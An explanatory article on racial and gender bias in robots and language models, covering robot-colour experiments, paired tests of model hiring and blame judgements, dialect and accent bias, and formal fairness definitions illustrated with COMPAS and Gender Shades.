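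Cave and Dihal predict three harms. White machines could strengthen the prejudice they reflect, including among people who hire for AI jobs. The machines could seem to rank above people of colour, leading users to trust a machine's decision about a Black applicant too readily. They could also focus public debate on the jobs of white professionals, although poorer people have more to lose. Cave and Dihal present the point about trust as speculation and say that all three harms need further investigation.

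### Experiments with robots of different colours

Much of the evidence that people see race in robots comes from *Robots and racism* (Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues, 2018). The researchers recoloured photographs of Nao, a small humanoid robot, to match the skin of white and Black people. When asked the robot's race, 53% to 70% of participants chose the intended one, and 7% to 20% chose "does not apply".

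The researchers then adapted a video game from a 2002 study in which players had to shoot armed men and spare unarmed ones. Those players were quicker to shoot armed Black men than armed white men, and quicker to spare unarmed white men than unarmed Black men. Bartneck and colleagues found a similar bias against the darker robots. The World Economic Forum (2019) reports that 163 people took part.

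In *Does Removing Stereotype Priming Remove Bias?* (2018), Ogunyale, Bryant and Howard objected that the researchers had made participants think about race by asking about it before the game. They showed 198 people videos of a black or a white toy-sized robot acting out emotions, without mentioning racial stereotypes. People recognised anger 64% of the time in the black robot and 59% in the white one, and happiness about half the time in both. They rated the two robots' emotions as about equally intense.

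This is weak evidence that priming caused the earlier bias. Recognising a dance-like gesture is a different task from deciding whether to shoot, and Ogunyale and colleagues had no primed group for comparison.

*Robots Can Be More Than Black And White* (Addison, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2019) tested the objection more directly by removing the human figures from the game and asking the 106 players about race only afterwards. Players still took longer to spare an unarmed Black robot than an unarmed white one, though only by about 6 milliseconds in 630. They shot armed robots of both colours equally fast, so the study replicated only half of the original pattern.

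In a second experiment, with 312 people, the researchers added brown robots and found no significant bias overall. They suggested that a wider range of colours might reduce prejudice, but the experiment didn't really test this, because they didn't randomly assign players to a game with or without brown robots. Each player also saw 10 examples of each combination of colour and object, compared with 32 in the first experiment, which made a difference of a few milliseconds much harder to detect. For one of the three robot models, players were still slower to spare the Black version.

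Other studies conflict too. Cave and Dihal cite research by Megan Strait and colleagues on online comments about videos of three female androids. The Black and East Asian androids each attracted more than twice as many dehumanising comments as the white one. Because the study used only one android of each race, something else about a particular machine or video could have provoked the comments. Banks and Koban (2022), in *A Kind Apart*, found that skin tone and male or female traits had "scant influence" on how people stereotyped a humanoid robot. Participants seemed to stereotype it mainly as a robot.

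The largest of these experiments asked people to choose a robot for a job. He, Zhang and Barfield (2025), in *From Human Bias to Robot Choice*, showed 421 Americans four workplaces without any people in them. For each one, participants picked from six robots that differed only in colour:

| Workplace | Light | Medium | Brown | Dark | Silver or teal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 27.9% | 15.0% | 7.6% | 4.3% | 45.1% |
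| Home tutoring | 23.5% | 9.3% | 5.5% | 6.7% | 55.1% |
| Construction site | 8.8% | 7.8% | 11.9% | 19.0% | 52.5% |
| Sports field | 8.1% | 8.1% | 15.2% | 20.0% | 48.7% |

Cave and Dihal's account of status would predict this pattern, but participants gave other reasons. According to Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?*, many said that white robots looked cleaner in a hospital and that dark ones would show less dirt on a building site. These reasons are sensible, but participants may still have been rationalising a prejudice, and dirt does not so easily explain why they chose dark robots for the sports field. The researchers could separate prejudice from concern about dirt by adding a cream and a navy blue robot. If people care only about dirt, they should send the navy robot to the building site as readily as the dark brown one.

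He and colleagues then showed another 617 people the same workplaces with a human worker in each. Some workers fitted an American stereotype, such as a white doctor, and others did not, such as a Latino doctor. Scientific American reported that these participants were nearly six times as likely as the first group to pick a robot that matched the worker. The figure actually compares workers who fitted the stereotype with workers who did not, and it is a ratio of odds. (The odds are the chance of picking the matching robot divided by the chance of not picking it.)

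Part of that ratio existed before anyone saw a worker. In the first experiment, people picked the colours that would match the stereotypical workers 17.3% of the time on average, and the colours that would match the others 7.8% of the time. The ratio of the odds is

(0.173 / 0.827) / (0.078 / 0.922) ≈ 2.5.

So even if the pictures of workers had no effect, the second experiment would have produced a sizeable ratio. The pictures may well have strengthened people's preferences, but by much less than a factor of six.

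All the participants were American, and they chose between pictures. Scientific American also interviewed Lionel Obadia, an anthropologist who watches people interact with real robots in Europe and Asia. He has not found race to be a significant factor there and doubts that results from the United States apply elsewhere. His caution is fair, but an observer could easily miss a difference of 6 milliseconds.

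### Is white plastic white?

Quillette's *The White of the AI* attacked Cave and Dihal's paper for having too little evidence. By its count, they relied on 39 images, several of which showed the same robot from different angles. It also accused them of leaving out counterexamples, including *Westworld*, the robot Pepper and Kyoko, the Japanese robot in *Ex Machina*. The paper does mention *Westworld* and Pepper, but not Kyoko.

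The complaint about the number of images is reasonable, but a larger count supports Cave and Dihal's description of real robots' colours. In *Do robots have race?* (2019), Sparrow examined 125 robots from a database of human-like machines. Ninety (72%) were mainly white, and only three were mostly black or brown. The rest were silver, grey or a bright colour.

The better objection in Quillette is that a white plastic robot is no more a white person than a white fridge is. Sparrow replies that a designer's reasons for choosing white do not determine what users see, and that experiments show people seeing race in robots. But the "white" robot in Bartneck and Addison's experiments had the colour of a white person's skin, so those experiments cannot show what people make of ordinary white plastic. Ogunyale and colleagues did use a robot in plain white plastic, but they never asked people what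 race they thought it was.

Sparrow also argues from exceptions. In 1930 the American company Westinghouse built a robot called Rastus as a caricature of a Black servant, with black rubber skin and exaggerated features. Sparrow suggests that if black rubber could make Rastus Black, white plastic may make other robots white. But people could see a race in Rastus and none in a plain white machine, and Sparrow says the question needs experiments.

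Quillette's objection therefore still holds for plain plastic robots. It is much weaker for Ava and the Terminator, which have white actors' faces, and it does not apply to the decision to leave African American English out of a voice assistant.

### Would more varied machines be better?

Companies could respond to Cave and Dihal's criticism by making Black and brown robots, but Sparrow thinks this could be worse. The word "robot" comes from a Czech word for forced labour, and robots in fiction have often stood in for slaves. Making robot servants that people see as Black would repeat that history, while making only white ones treats white bodies as the human standard. UNESCO objects to female assistants for a similar reason, because they represent women mainly as servants.

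This is a strong objection to filling service jobs with machines of one minority identity, but a weaker objection to letting users choose a machine's identity. A Black user who wants an assistant to speak her own dialect is not asking for a copy of the Black housemaids of her grandmother's generation. But a company cannot control what other customers choose. If they follow the pattern in He's experiment, hospitals will buy light-colored robots and builders will buy dark ones.

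*Stereotypical nationality representations in HRI* describes Sparrow's proposal that designers could avoid skin colours by using colours such as blue or green, or could make robots less human-like. Designers would give up little by avoiding skin colours, since silver and teal were the most popular colours overall among He's participants. However, Sparrow warns that people might see even a silver robot as white. Making robots less human-like would sacrifice some of the social quality that makers of humanoid robots want.

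Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus, which is mostly white with a black head, shows how hard it is to predict which race, if any, people will see in a robot. Scientific American reports that one critic of the 2021 concept saw blackface and the fantasy of a controllable Black servant, whereas Sparrow thinks he sees the robot as white. Obadia suspects that people who expect to find race in robots start to see it in the robots' colours. Before settling on a design, a manufacturer could show it to people in several countries and, without mentioning race, ask them to describe it.

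## How current models treat men, women and racial groups

Recent tests of how language models treat men, women and racial groups seem to contradict one another. Several models slightly favour women and Black applicants when screening job applications, and models blame men more than women for the same behaviour when judging quarrels. Yet they almost never make an animal in a story female, and some associate African American English with negative stereotypes.

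### Changing one detail at a time

Most of these results come from *paired tests*, like the one in which Cowgill and colleagues changed only an applicant's gender. With language models, researchers change a name, pronoun, accent or dialect and compare the answers. Social scientists have tested human decision-makers this way for at least fifty years, for example by sending employers matching résumés under different names.

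In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) created 24,024 pairs of applicants for entry-level jobs in the United States. The two applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. The model had to answer yes or no to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

Only pairs that received different answers affect the result. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the white-named applicant got a yes, and *c* is the number in which only the Black-named applicant did, the gap is (*b* − *c*) / 24,024. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, this was

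(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

in favour of white names. Chance is not a plausible explanation. If each of those 1,396 pairs had been a coin toss, about 698 would have favoured the white name, and 953 is more than 13 standard deviations above that.

Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, but most of the differences cancelled out, leaving a net gap of 3 points in favour of Black names. Some answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to race, since models can react to any change of wording. Comparing two white-sounding names would show how often that happens.

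Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) describe a more serious limitation in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. If an employer's software deletes every name before rating applications, a test that swaps names will find no bias, even though an applicant's college or way of writing might still reveal her race. In their data, removing names and pronouns had little effect on the differences in ratings between groups of real applicants. A paired test also cannot show whether the applicants a model rates highly would be good employees.

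### Hiring

Gaebler and colleagues began with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and answers to recorded interview questions. They made eight versions of each application, changing names, pronouns and similar clues so that the applicant appeared to be a man or a woman, and Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. They then asked language models to summarise each version and rate the applicant from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

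The first eight models tested rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above white ones, though the racial gaps were smaller in Mistral's models. Knowledge at Wharton, reporting on a later version of the study with 11 models, describes the differences as modest, often a few percentage points.

The Texas district is unusually diverse, which might have affected the models' answers. So the researchers replaced its name with that of a mostly white district in West Virginia, but GPT-3.5 still favoured the same groups. It also favoured them when the researchers told it to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines.

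Gao and colleagues tested 14 models for racial gaps and 13 for gender gaps. Only the oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names or men. Its racial gap was slightly larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment had found among large American employers. Some of their results, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Racial gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 for white names | 1.92 for men |
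| Claude 3 Haiku | None clear | 5.80 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 for Black names | None clear |
| GPT-5.4-mini | None clear | None clear |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the bias reversed between generations of models, and suggest that changes in tuning caused this. But only one of their models, GPT-3.5, dates from 2023, and it also favoured women and minorities in Gaebler's experiment. The two teams may have used different versions of it. They also set different tasks: Gaebler and colleagues asked for a summary and a score for a would-be teacher, while Gao and colleagues asked for one word about an entry-level job. It seems that one model can favour different groups in different hiring tasks.

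Ranking applicants can make a small preference look very large. In 2024, researchers at the University of Washington found that three language models ranking résumés favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time. The models never favoured Black men's names over white men's. Suppose two résumés differ only in the name, and a model scores them 0.71 and 0.70. An employer that interviews everyone above 0.6 would interview both applicants, but one that ranks them would always put the same applicant first.

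A human reviewer may not correct the model's preference. In another University of Washington experiment, 528 people chose between job candidates. They showed little bias without recommendations, but when a simulated AI system gave them biased ones, their choices showed the same bias.

The combination of race and gender can also matter. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a résumé study in which Black women's outcomes differed from those of both Black men and white women.

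According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Tests of general-purpose models can't settle this case, because Workday's software may behave differently.

### Who gets the blame

The gaps are larger when people ask a chatbot about their own bad behaviour. Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) built GAMA-Bench in *Harsher on Male?*, a set of 1,298 scenarios in which the narrator has treated someone badly. In one, the narrator keeps bees with a partner and diverts money meant for the bees' winter sugar. One version begins "I am a man" and mentions a girlfriend, and the other begins "I am a woman" and mentions a boyfriend. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored the replies for harsh wording, empathy and whether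 they put all the blame on the narrator.

All ten models were harsher on men. In conflicts within couples, they put the full blame on men an average of 23 percentage points more often than on women. GPT-5.4 fully blamed men 90% of the time and women 68% of the time. The gap ranged from 7.5 points for Kimi 2.5, which blamed nearly everyone, to 37 points for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. In conflicts at work or in public, the average gap was only 6 points.

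The gap in full blame was largest for invasions of privacy (26 points), where physical strength hardly matters, and smallest for minor violence (19 points). This weakens the argument that the gap is justified because a man who shoves his girlfriend is usually more dangerous than a woman who shoves her boyfriend. But the models may have blamed almost anyone for violence, which would have left less room for a gap.

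The scoring may be biased, because Gemini 3 Pro, which scored the replies, was one of the ten models that treated men more harshly. It might also give a higher blame score to a reply that mentions a girlfriend. The researchers repeated the scoring with GPT-5.4, which has the same bias, and the direction of the gap was the same in 97.5% of cases. Three people provided a better check by comparing 200 pairs of replies without being told the narrator's gender. Their majority judgement matched Gemini's 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the measure.

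The scenarios about couples also changed the gender of the person who behaved badly and the gender of the person they mistreated at the same time. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) varied the two genders separately in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*. They took 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault, and had GPT-4o rewrite each post with all four combinations of men and women.

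In one post, a man refused to move near his partner's university because of rent and student debt. All four models in the study sided with him when the partner was his boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was his girlfriend.

Depending on the model, gender changed between 5% and 19% of verdicts, and most of the changes favoured women. Leaving out an interaction that was close to zero and a term for each post, the researchers' equation is

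log odds of blame = β₀ + β₁ × (narrator is a woman) + β₂ × (other person is a woman),

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. For GPT-5 mini, β₁ was −0.43 and β₂ was 2.22. The difference between a man who wrongs a woman and a woman who wrongs a man is therefore 2.22 + 0.43 = 2.65, and 84% of it comes from the gender of the person they wronged. In the other three models, that share is between 74% and 92%.

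If the models in GAMA-Bench work similarly, most of their gap in conflicts between partners reflects greater concern for a mistreated woman rather than greater leniency towards a woman who behaves badly. This would help explain the smaller gap in public conflicts, which didn't specify the other person's gender.

A β₂ of 2.22 means that, for a given post, making the other person a woman multiplies the odds of blame by about nine. Most posts were not close calls, so over all the comparisons GPT-5 mini's verdicts shifted in women's favour by a net of only 4.8 percentage points.

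The models blamed both men and women more when their partner was a woman, by about the same amount. Harsher judgment of people in straight couples would not by itself explain this. Changing the partner from a man to a woman makes a man's couple straight and a woman's couple gay, so that bias would have raised the blame on men and lowered it on women.

### Stories with almost no female animals

A paired test swaps the gender of someone already mentioned, so it would not reveal that a model rarely writes about women. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models to continue a story in which an animal of unspecified gender says that it must go to the river, a farm, a kitchen or a store. They used seven animals, including a bear and a cat, and recorded the pronouns in 23,800 stories. In an earlier survey, 1,327 people had completed a nearly identical story about the river.

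| Storytellers | "It", "they" or no pronoun | "He" | "She" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, river | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% |
| Models, river | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% |
| Models, all four places | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% |

Male animals were 21% less common in the models' river stories than in people's, and female animals were 79% less common. GPT-5.1 made 65% of its animals male, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4o and under 12% for OLMo 3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest share of female animals, at 3.8%. Mistral Medium wrote nine female animals in 4,200 stories, and all nine were cats.

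In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), senior researcher Melanie Walsh said she suspects developers of using neutral language to avoid gender bias. The study did not test this. English speakers often call an animal "it", so the models' neutral pronouns may not come from an effort to avoid bias. Neither possibility explains why the models avoided "she" so much more than "he". Because OLMo 3 is an open model, researchers could try the same prompts on versions its developers had not yet tuned.

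A single story about a male bear is harmless, but a parent who generated 100 animal stories with a typical mix of these models would get about 41 male heroes and 2 female ones.

### Dialect and accent

Dialect signals a person's race or gender less directly than a name or pronoun does. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that language models reacted very differently to the two kinds of signal. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes when a text mentioned African Americans, but negative ones when only the dialect implied the speaker's race (for example, "she be working late" instead of "she usually works late"). The contrast was especially strong in models tuned on human feedback, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

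Those models are old, but newer tests still find dialect bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias grows when a model compares texts in two dialects directly. An employer might therefore get a more biased answer by asking a chatbot to choose between two cover letters than by asking it to score each one separately. The study measured which stereotypes the models attached to the writing, and it leaves open how much these affect real decisions.

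Researchers can't change a dialect as cleanly as a name, because the new version has different grammar and perhaps different vocabulary, and it may seem less formal. A model that penalises all informal writing would also fail the test, although it would need a different remedy. Adding a third version in informal standard English would help to separate the effect of dialect from that of informality.

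Training data and tuning may both contribute. According to *Dialect vs Demographics*, African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training datasets. The paper also cites research in which reward models, which stand in for human raters, were about 4% less accurate on average on texts in the dialect and often scored standard English higher.

A model can respond differently to the same spoken words depending on the voice. In *VIBE* (2026), a test of 12 audio models, accents affected advice most and reviews of job candidates least, with averages of 8.25 and 1.97 on an index of how much answers differed between accents. The recordings came from only 24 speakers, so other features of individual voices could have influenced these figures, but the models ranked similarly on a second set of recordings.

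*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested three speech models and found that they were about equally polite to everyone. When a language model compared pairs of replies for respectfulness, it rated 88% of the pairs as ties. Helpfulness varied more by accent. LFM2-Audio's average helpfulness score was 0.59 points higher for its best-served accent, southern British, than for its worst-served, eastern European. For Qwen3-Omni, the gap was 0.14 points. In a separate comparison in which the judge picked the best and worst replies, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English.

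These results suggest that checking for rude replies is not enough. A user with an eastern European accent might get a polite answer without being able to tell that it leaves out something useful.

### Is longer reasoning a sign of prejudice?

In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words as quickly as they can by pressing one of two keys. They tend to be faster when, for example, men's names share a key with career words and women's names with family words than when the researcher reverses the pairs. Psychologists treat this difference in speed as evidence of an automatic association.

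In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2026), Lee and Lai adapted the test for models that write out their reasoning before answering. They told a model to file men under career and women under family, or the reverse, and gave it a name. They counted the tokens, or small pieces of text, in the model's reasoning instead of timing it. In their example, a model used 64 tokens to file Steve under career and 192 to file him under family.

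Four of the five models generally used more tokens when the instruction went against a stereotype. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more on average. In the tests of race and gender, the fifth model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used more tokens when the instruction followed a stereotype.

Extra reasoning is not in itself prejudice. All five models also used more tokens when they had to group flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, a task that involves no social group. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a more general explanation in *The First Impression Problem*. They found that a reasoning model quickly forms a first guess and tends to reflect excessively when its later reasoning conflicts with that guess. An instruction to group the name Steve with family words could trigger the same process.

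Linking Black people's names with unpleasant words is troubling, unlike linking wasps with unpleasant words, because a model might later use the link in a decision about someone. But Lee and Lai measured the length of the model's reasoning, which does not show that the model treated anyone worse. In the example, the model categorized Steve correctly both times.

A model may also write more because it is being careful. Claude discussed the task's relevance to bias in its reasoning far more often than the other models did. But caution doesn't explain the whole pattern, since the models that rarely discussed bias still used extra tokens on pairings that went against stereotypes.

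Refusals are just as hard to interpret. Almost all of them came in the tests that paired white and Black Americans with pleasant and unpleasant words, and 85% of o3-mini's came when the instruction went against the stereotype. Lee and Lai conclude that o3-mini suppresses information that challenges stereotypes. But that instruction links white people with unpleasant words as well as Black people with pleasant ones, so the model may have been refusing to insult white people. Counting its refusals separately for white and Black names would help settle this.

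In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that stronger associations between words and groups predicted discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks across ten models. This does not show that longer reasoning predicts discrimination. To test that, a researcher could check whether the models that use the most extra tokens also make the most biased hiring decisions.

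Letting a model reason for longer may even reduce bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used a test in which models assign words to one of two groups. Its score is

*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of words in two categories that the model gives to the stereotypical group. If a model assigns seven of eight career words to Ben and seven of eight home words to Julia, the score is 0.875 + 0.875 − 1 = 0.75. Random answers would average zero. Switching on reasoning lowered the scores for some stereotypes. But Jia and colleagues found no significant reduction, and reasoning did not reliably narrow the gaps in GAMA-Bench either. Whether it helps seems to depend on the task.

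### Text, tuning and task

Models learn stereotypes from their training text that can help or harm the same person. Psychologists have long found that people rate women as kinder than men but associate men more with competence and authority. A model that learns both stereotypes could side with a woman in a quarrel and make the hero of a story male. The Gender Equity Policy Institute notes that when GPT-4 ranked likely diagnoses for a breathless patient with a blood clot in the lungs, it ranked panic or anxiety higher if the patient was a woman. A stereotype of women as vulnerable could make a model more sympathetic to this patient in an argument, but it could also keep her from getting the right treatment.

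Such errors can do serious damage, as the Institute says. But the recent résumé tests fit poorly with its claim that the same pattern of disadvantage to women appears in every area it examined, including hiring.

Developers then tune models to avoid obvious prejudice, which may overcorrect in some cases and miss others. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler and colleagues hypothesise that this tuning is why models slightly favoured women and minorities. Si and colleagues have more direct evidence from Qwen3 models, in which tuning often increased the harshness towards men. But larger models tended to show bigger gaps, so tuning may have strengthened a tendency they had already learned from text.

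Tuning could reverse a model's bias when a name indicates race but leave it unchanged when dialect does. In a hypothetical case, training text lowers a model's ratings of Black applicants by 3 points, whether their names or their dialect indicate their race. Tuning then adds 4 points for a distinctively Black name but nothing for the dialect. The model now favours Black names by 1 point and still penalises the dialect by 3.

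Which of these learned tendencies affects a model's answer depends on the task. A yes-or-no decision may hide a preference that a ranking would expose, and a model can choose a character's gender in an open-ended story but not when it assesses a résumé. Gaebler and colleagues therefore recommend testing a model on each job it will do. A company that screens cover letters could prepare four versions of each letter, pairing a white or a Black name with standard or African American English. It could then see whether an applicant loses more from her dialect than she gains from her name.

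## What fairness across groups requires

Suppose the company's tool passes 30% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants. The tool may be biased, or the two groups may differ in experience, and people disagree about whether such a difference would make the gap fair. Computer scientists have turned the main positions into formulas and proved that a system usually can't satisfy all of them.

### Four definitions

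In these formulas, *Y* is 1 for people who have the property the system is meant to detect, such as the ability to do a job, and 0 for everyone else. *Ŷ* is 1 for people the system selects, and *G* is a person's group.

*Equal selection rates*, also called statistical parity, means that the system selects the same share of each group:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = a) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = b).

The moral idea behind selecting equal shares of each group is that groups should share opportunities and burdens evenly, especially if the differences between them come from past injustice. But the formula leaves out *Y*, the fact being predicted, such as whether a person is qualified or ill. A firm could satisfy the formula by hiring the best male applicants and picking the same share of female applicants at random. A cancer test that flagged equal shares of two groups would be inaccurate if the cancer were much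 more common in one of them.

*Equal error rates* takes *Y* into account:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = a) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = b), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1.

This has the same form as measurement invariance, with the system's decision in place of the scowl. When *y* is 1, the formula compares true positive rates, the share of people with the property whom the system correctly identifies in each group. When *y* is 0, it compares false positive rates. The idea is that people who are alike in the relevant way should face the same risk of a mistake, whatever their group.

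*Equal predictive value* reverses the question and looks at the people the system selected:

P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *G* = a) = P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *G* = b).

On this view, a system's answer should mean the same thing for everyone. If 80% of the men a hiring tool recommends can do the job but only 50% of the women can, a manager who knows this has reason to trust the tool less when it recommends a woman.

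*Individual fairness*, which Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), compares people instead of groups:

*D*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *x*′).

The right-hand side measures how much two people differ for the purpose at hand, and the left-hand side measures how differently the system treats them. If two applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of an interview may differ by at most five percentage points. This is the old principle of treating like cases alike, and its weakness is that someone has to decide which cases are alike. If two applicants differ only in that one took two years off to look after a child, the employer has to decide whether that difference should count, because the formula doesn't determine it.

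### COMPAS

These definitions came into open conflict over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to be arrested again. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared its scores with what happened to thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, over the following two years. They counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk":

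| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who stayed out of trouble, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, considered the tool fair. It pointed to figures like those in the last row, which show that a higher-risk rating meant roughly the same thing for both groups.

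Both sides had their figures right. ProPublica was asking for equal error rates and Northpointe for equal predictive value.

### Why a system can't have everything

Take two invented groups of 1,000 people. The *base rate*, or share of people who will be rearrested, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. A program finds 80% of those people in each group and wrongly flags 20% of the others:

| | Group A | Group B | Group B, with predictive value equalised |
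|---|---|---|---|
| Will be rearrested | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 160 | 160 |
| Others flagged | 100 | 160 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Predictive value | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Share of group flagged | 50% | 32% | 20% |

The error rates are equal, but a flag is correct 80% of the time in group A and only 50% in group B, because B has more people who could be wrongly flagged and fewer who could be correctly flagged. Raising B's predictive value to 80% while still finding the same 160 people requires cutting the false flags from 160 to 40, which gives a false positive rate of 5%. Among people who will not be rearrested, those in A are then four times as likely to be flagged as those in B.

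Equal selection rates would make matters worse. To flag half of group B, the program would have to pick 500 people. At most 200 of them would be rearrested, so its predictive value for the group could not exceed 40%.

The last column is also optimistic, because removing only the false flags would require better information. If a court just required a higher score before flagging anyone in B, it would also lose some of the 160 correct flags.

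Alexandra Chouldechova gave the general rule in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). If *p* is the base rate, PPV the predictive value and TPR the true positive rate, then

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

For group A, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1, and for group B it is 0.25. So if PPV and TPR are the same in both groups, B's false positive rate has to be a quarter of A's. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if PPV is 100%, because then no one is wrongly flagged and the false positive rate is zero in every group.

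Northpointe's defenders usually made a claim about scores rather than flags. A score is *calibrated* if, in each group separately, 30% of the people given a 30% chance of rearrest are rearrested. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, asked whether a calibrated score could also be balanced. A score is balanced if both groups have the same average score among people who will be rearrested, and also among people who won't be.

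The proof that it usually can't is short. Let *s*₁ be the average score of people who will be rearrested and *s*₀ the average score of the others. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

*p* = *p* × *s*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *s*₀, which gives *s*₀ = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *s*₁).

In group A this becomes *s*₀ = 1 − *s*₁, and in group B it becomes *s*₀ = 0.25 × (1 − *s*₁). Balance requires the same *s*₀ and *s*₁ in both groups, and the only values that fit both equations are *s*₁ = 1 and *s*₀ = 0, so the score must predict perfectly. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and an imperfect score can satisfy both, though it will not automatically be balanced. Giving everyone the base rate as their score meets every condition, but it gives the court no information about any individual.

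Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all the conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. COMPAS met neither requirement. By ProPublica's figures, its predictions were right about two-thirds of the time.

The theorem also applies to human judges, so replacing COMPAS with people would not avoid it. But it doesn't justify every gap, because a more accurate program can have a smaller one. If the program in the invented example correctly flagged 95% of the people who will be rearrested and wrongly flagged only 2% of the others, its predictive value would be 98% in group A and 92% in group B, shrinking the gap from 30 points to six.

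### Which definition should give way?

Which error rates matter most for fairness depends largely on what happens to the people a system flags. If a flag keeps someone in jail, a false positive seriously harms a person who would have done nothing wrong, so ProPublica's comparison of false positive rates is important. True positive rates matter more when the flag brings help with housing or addiction, because the greater harm is then to people the system misses.

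But error rates depend on who is in the group as well as on how the system treats them, a drawback that Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel stressed in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). Suppose police start arresting 200 more people from group B for trivial offences, and the program correctly rates them all as low risk. The 160 false flags now come out of 1,000 people instead of 800, so the false positive rate falls from 20% to 16%, even though nobody is better off and 200 people have been arrested unnecessarily.

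Calibration can also hide unfairness. A bank might score two groups in which half the people would repay a loan. It knows a lot about group A and gives half of its members a 90% chance of repaying and the rest 10%. It knows little about group B, whose members all get 60% or 40%. Every score could be perfectly calibrated, yet a bank that lends only above 70% will lend to half of A and to nobody in B. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes how groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores, so a system that picks the highest scores is likely to under-select them. The bank could help by gathering better information about B, although none of the formulas require it.

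The formulas also assume that *Y* measures the right outcome. COMPAS's developers could observe only arrests, which depend partly on where police patrol, as in predictive policing. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and a score that is calibrated for arrest will overstate Black defendants' risk of committing a crime. Nobody can measure that error with arrest records alone.

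### Gender Shades and the size of groups

All these comparisons start from a list of groups, and a list that is too short can hide the worst errors. The best-known demonstration is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for classifying faces as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries.

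Microsoft's software misclassified 6.3% of the faces overall, including 10.7% of the women and 12.9% of the darker-skinned people. But it misclassified 20.8% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. IBM's software misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women.

Separate breakdowns by gender and skin tone at least hinted at the problem here, but they can also miss it entirely. For example, software could make errors on 10% of lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women, and on 2% of lighter-skinned women and darker-skinned men. If the four groups are the same size, the error rate is 6% for men, women, lighter-skinned people and darker-skinned people alike.

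The companies responded quickly. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the software and found that errors on darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft and 17% for IBM. Amazon's software, which the original study had not tested, got 31% of them wrong. Naming companies seems to have led them to fix the fault but not to have prompted others to look for it. In 2020, IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling it to American police. NIST's tests are better evidence of how well software recognises a particular person, because *Gender Shades* tested only how well it guesses gender.

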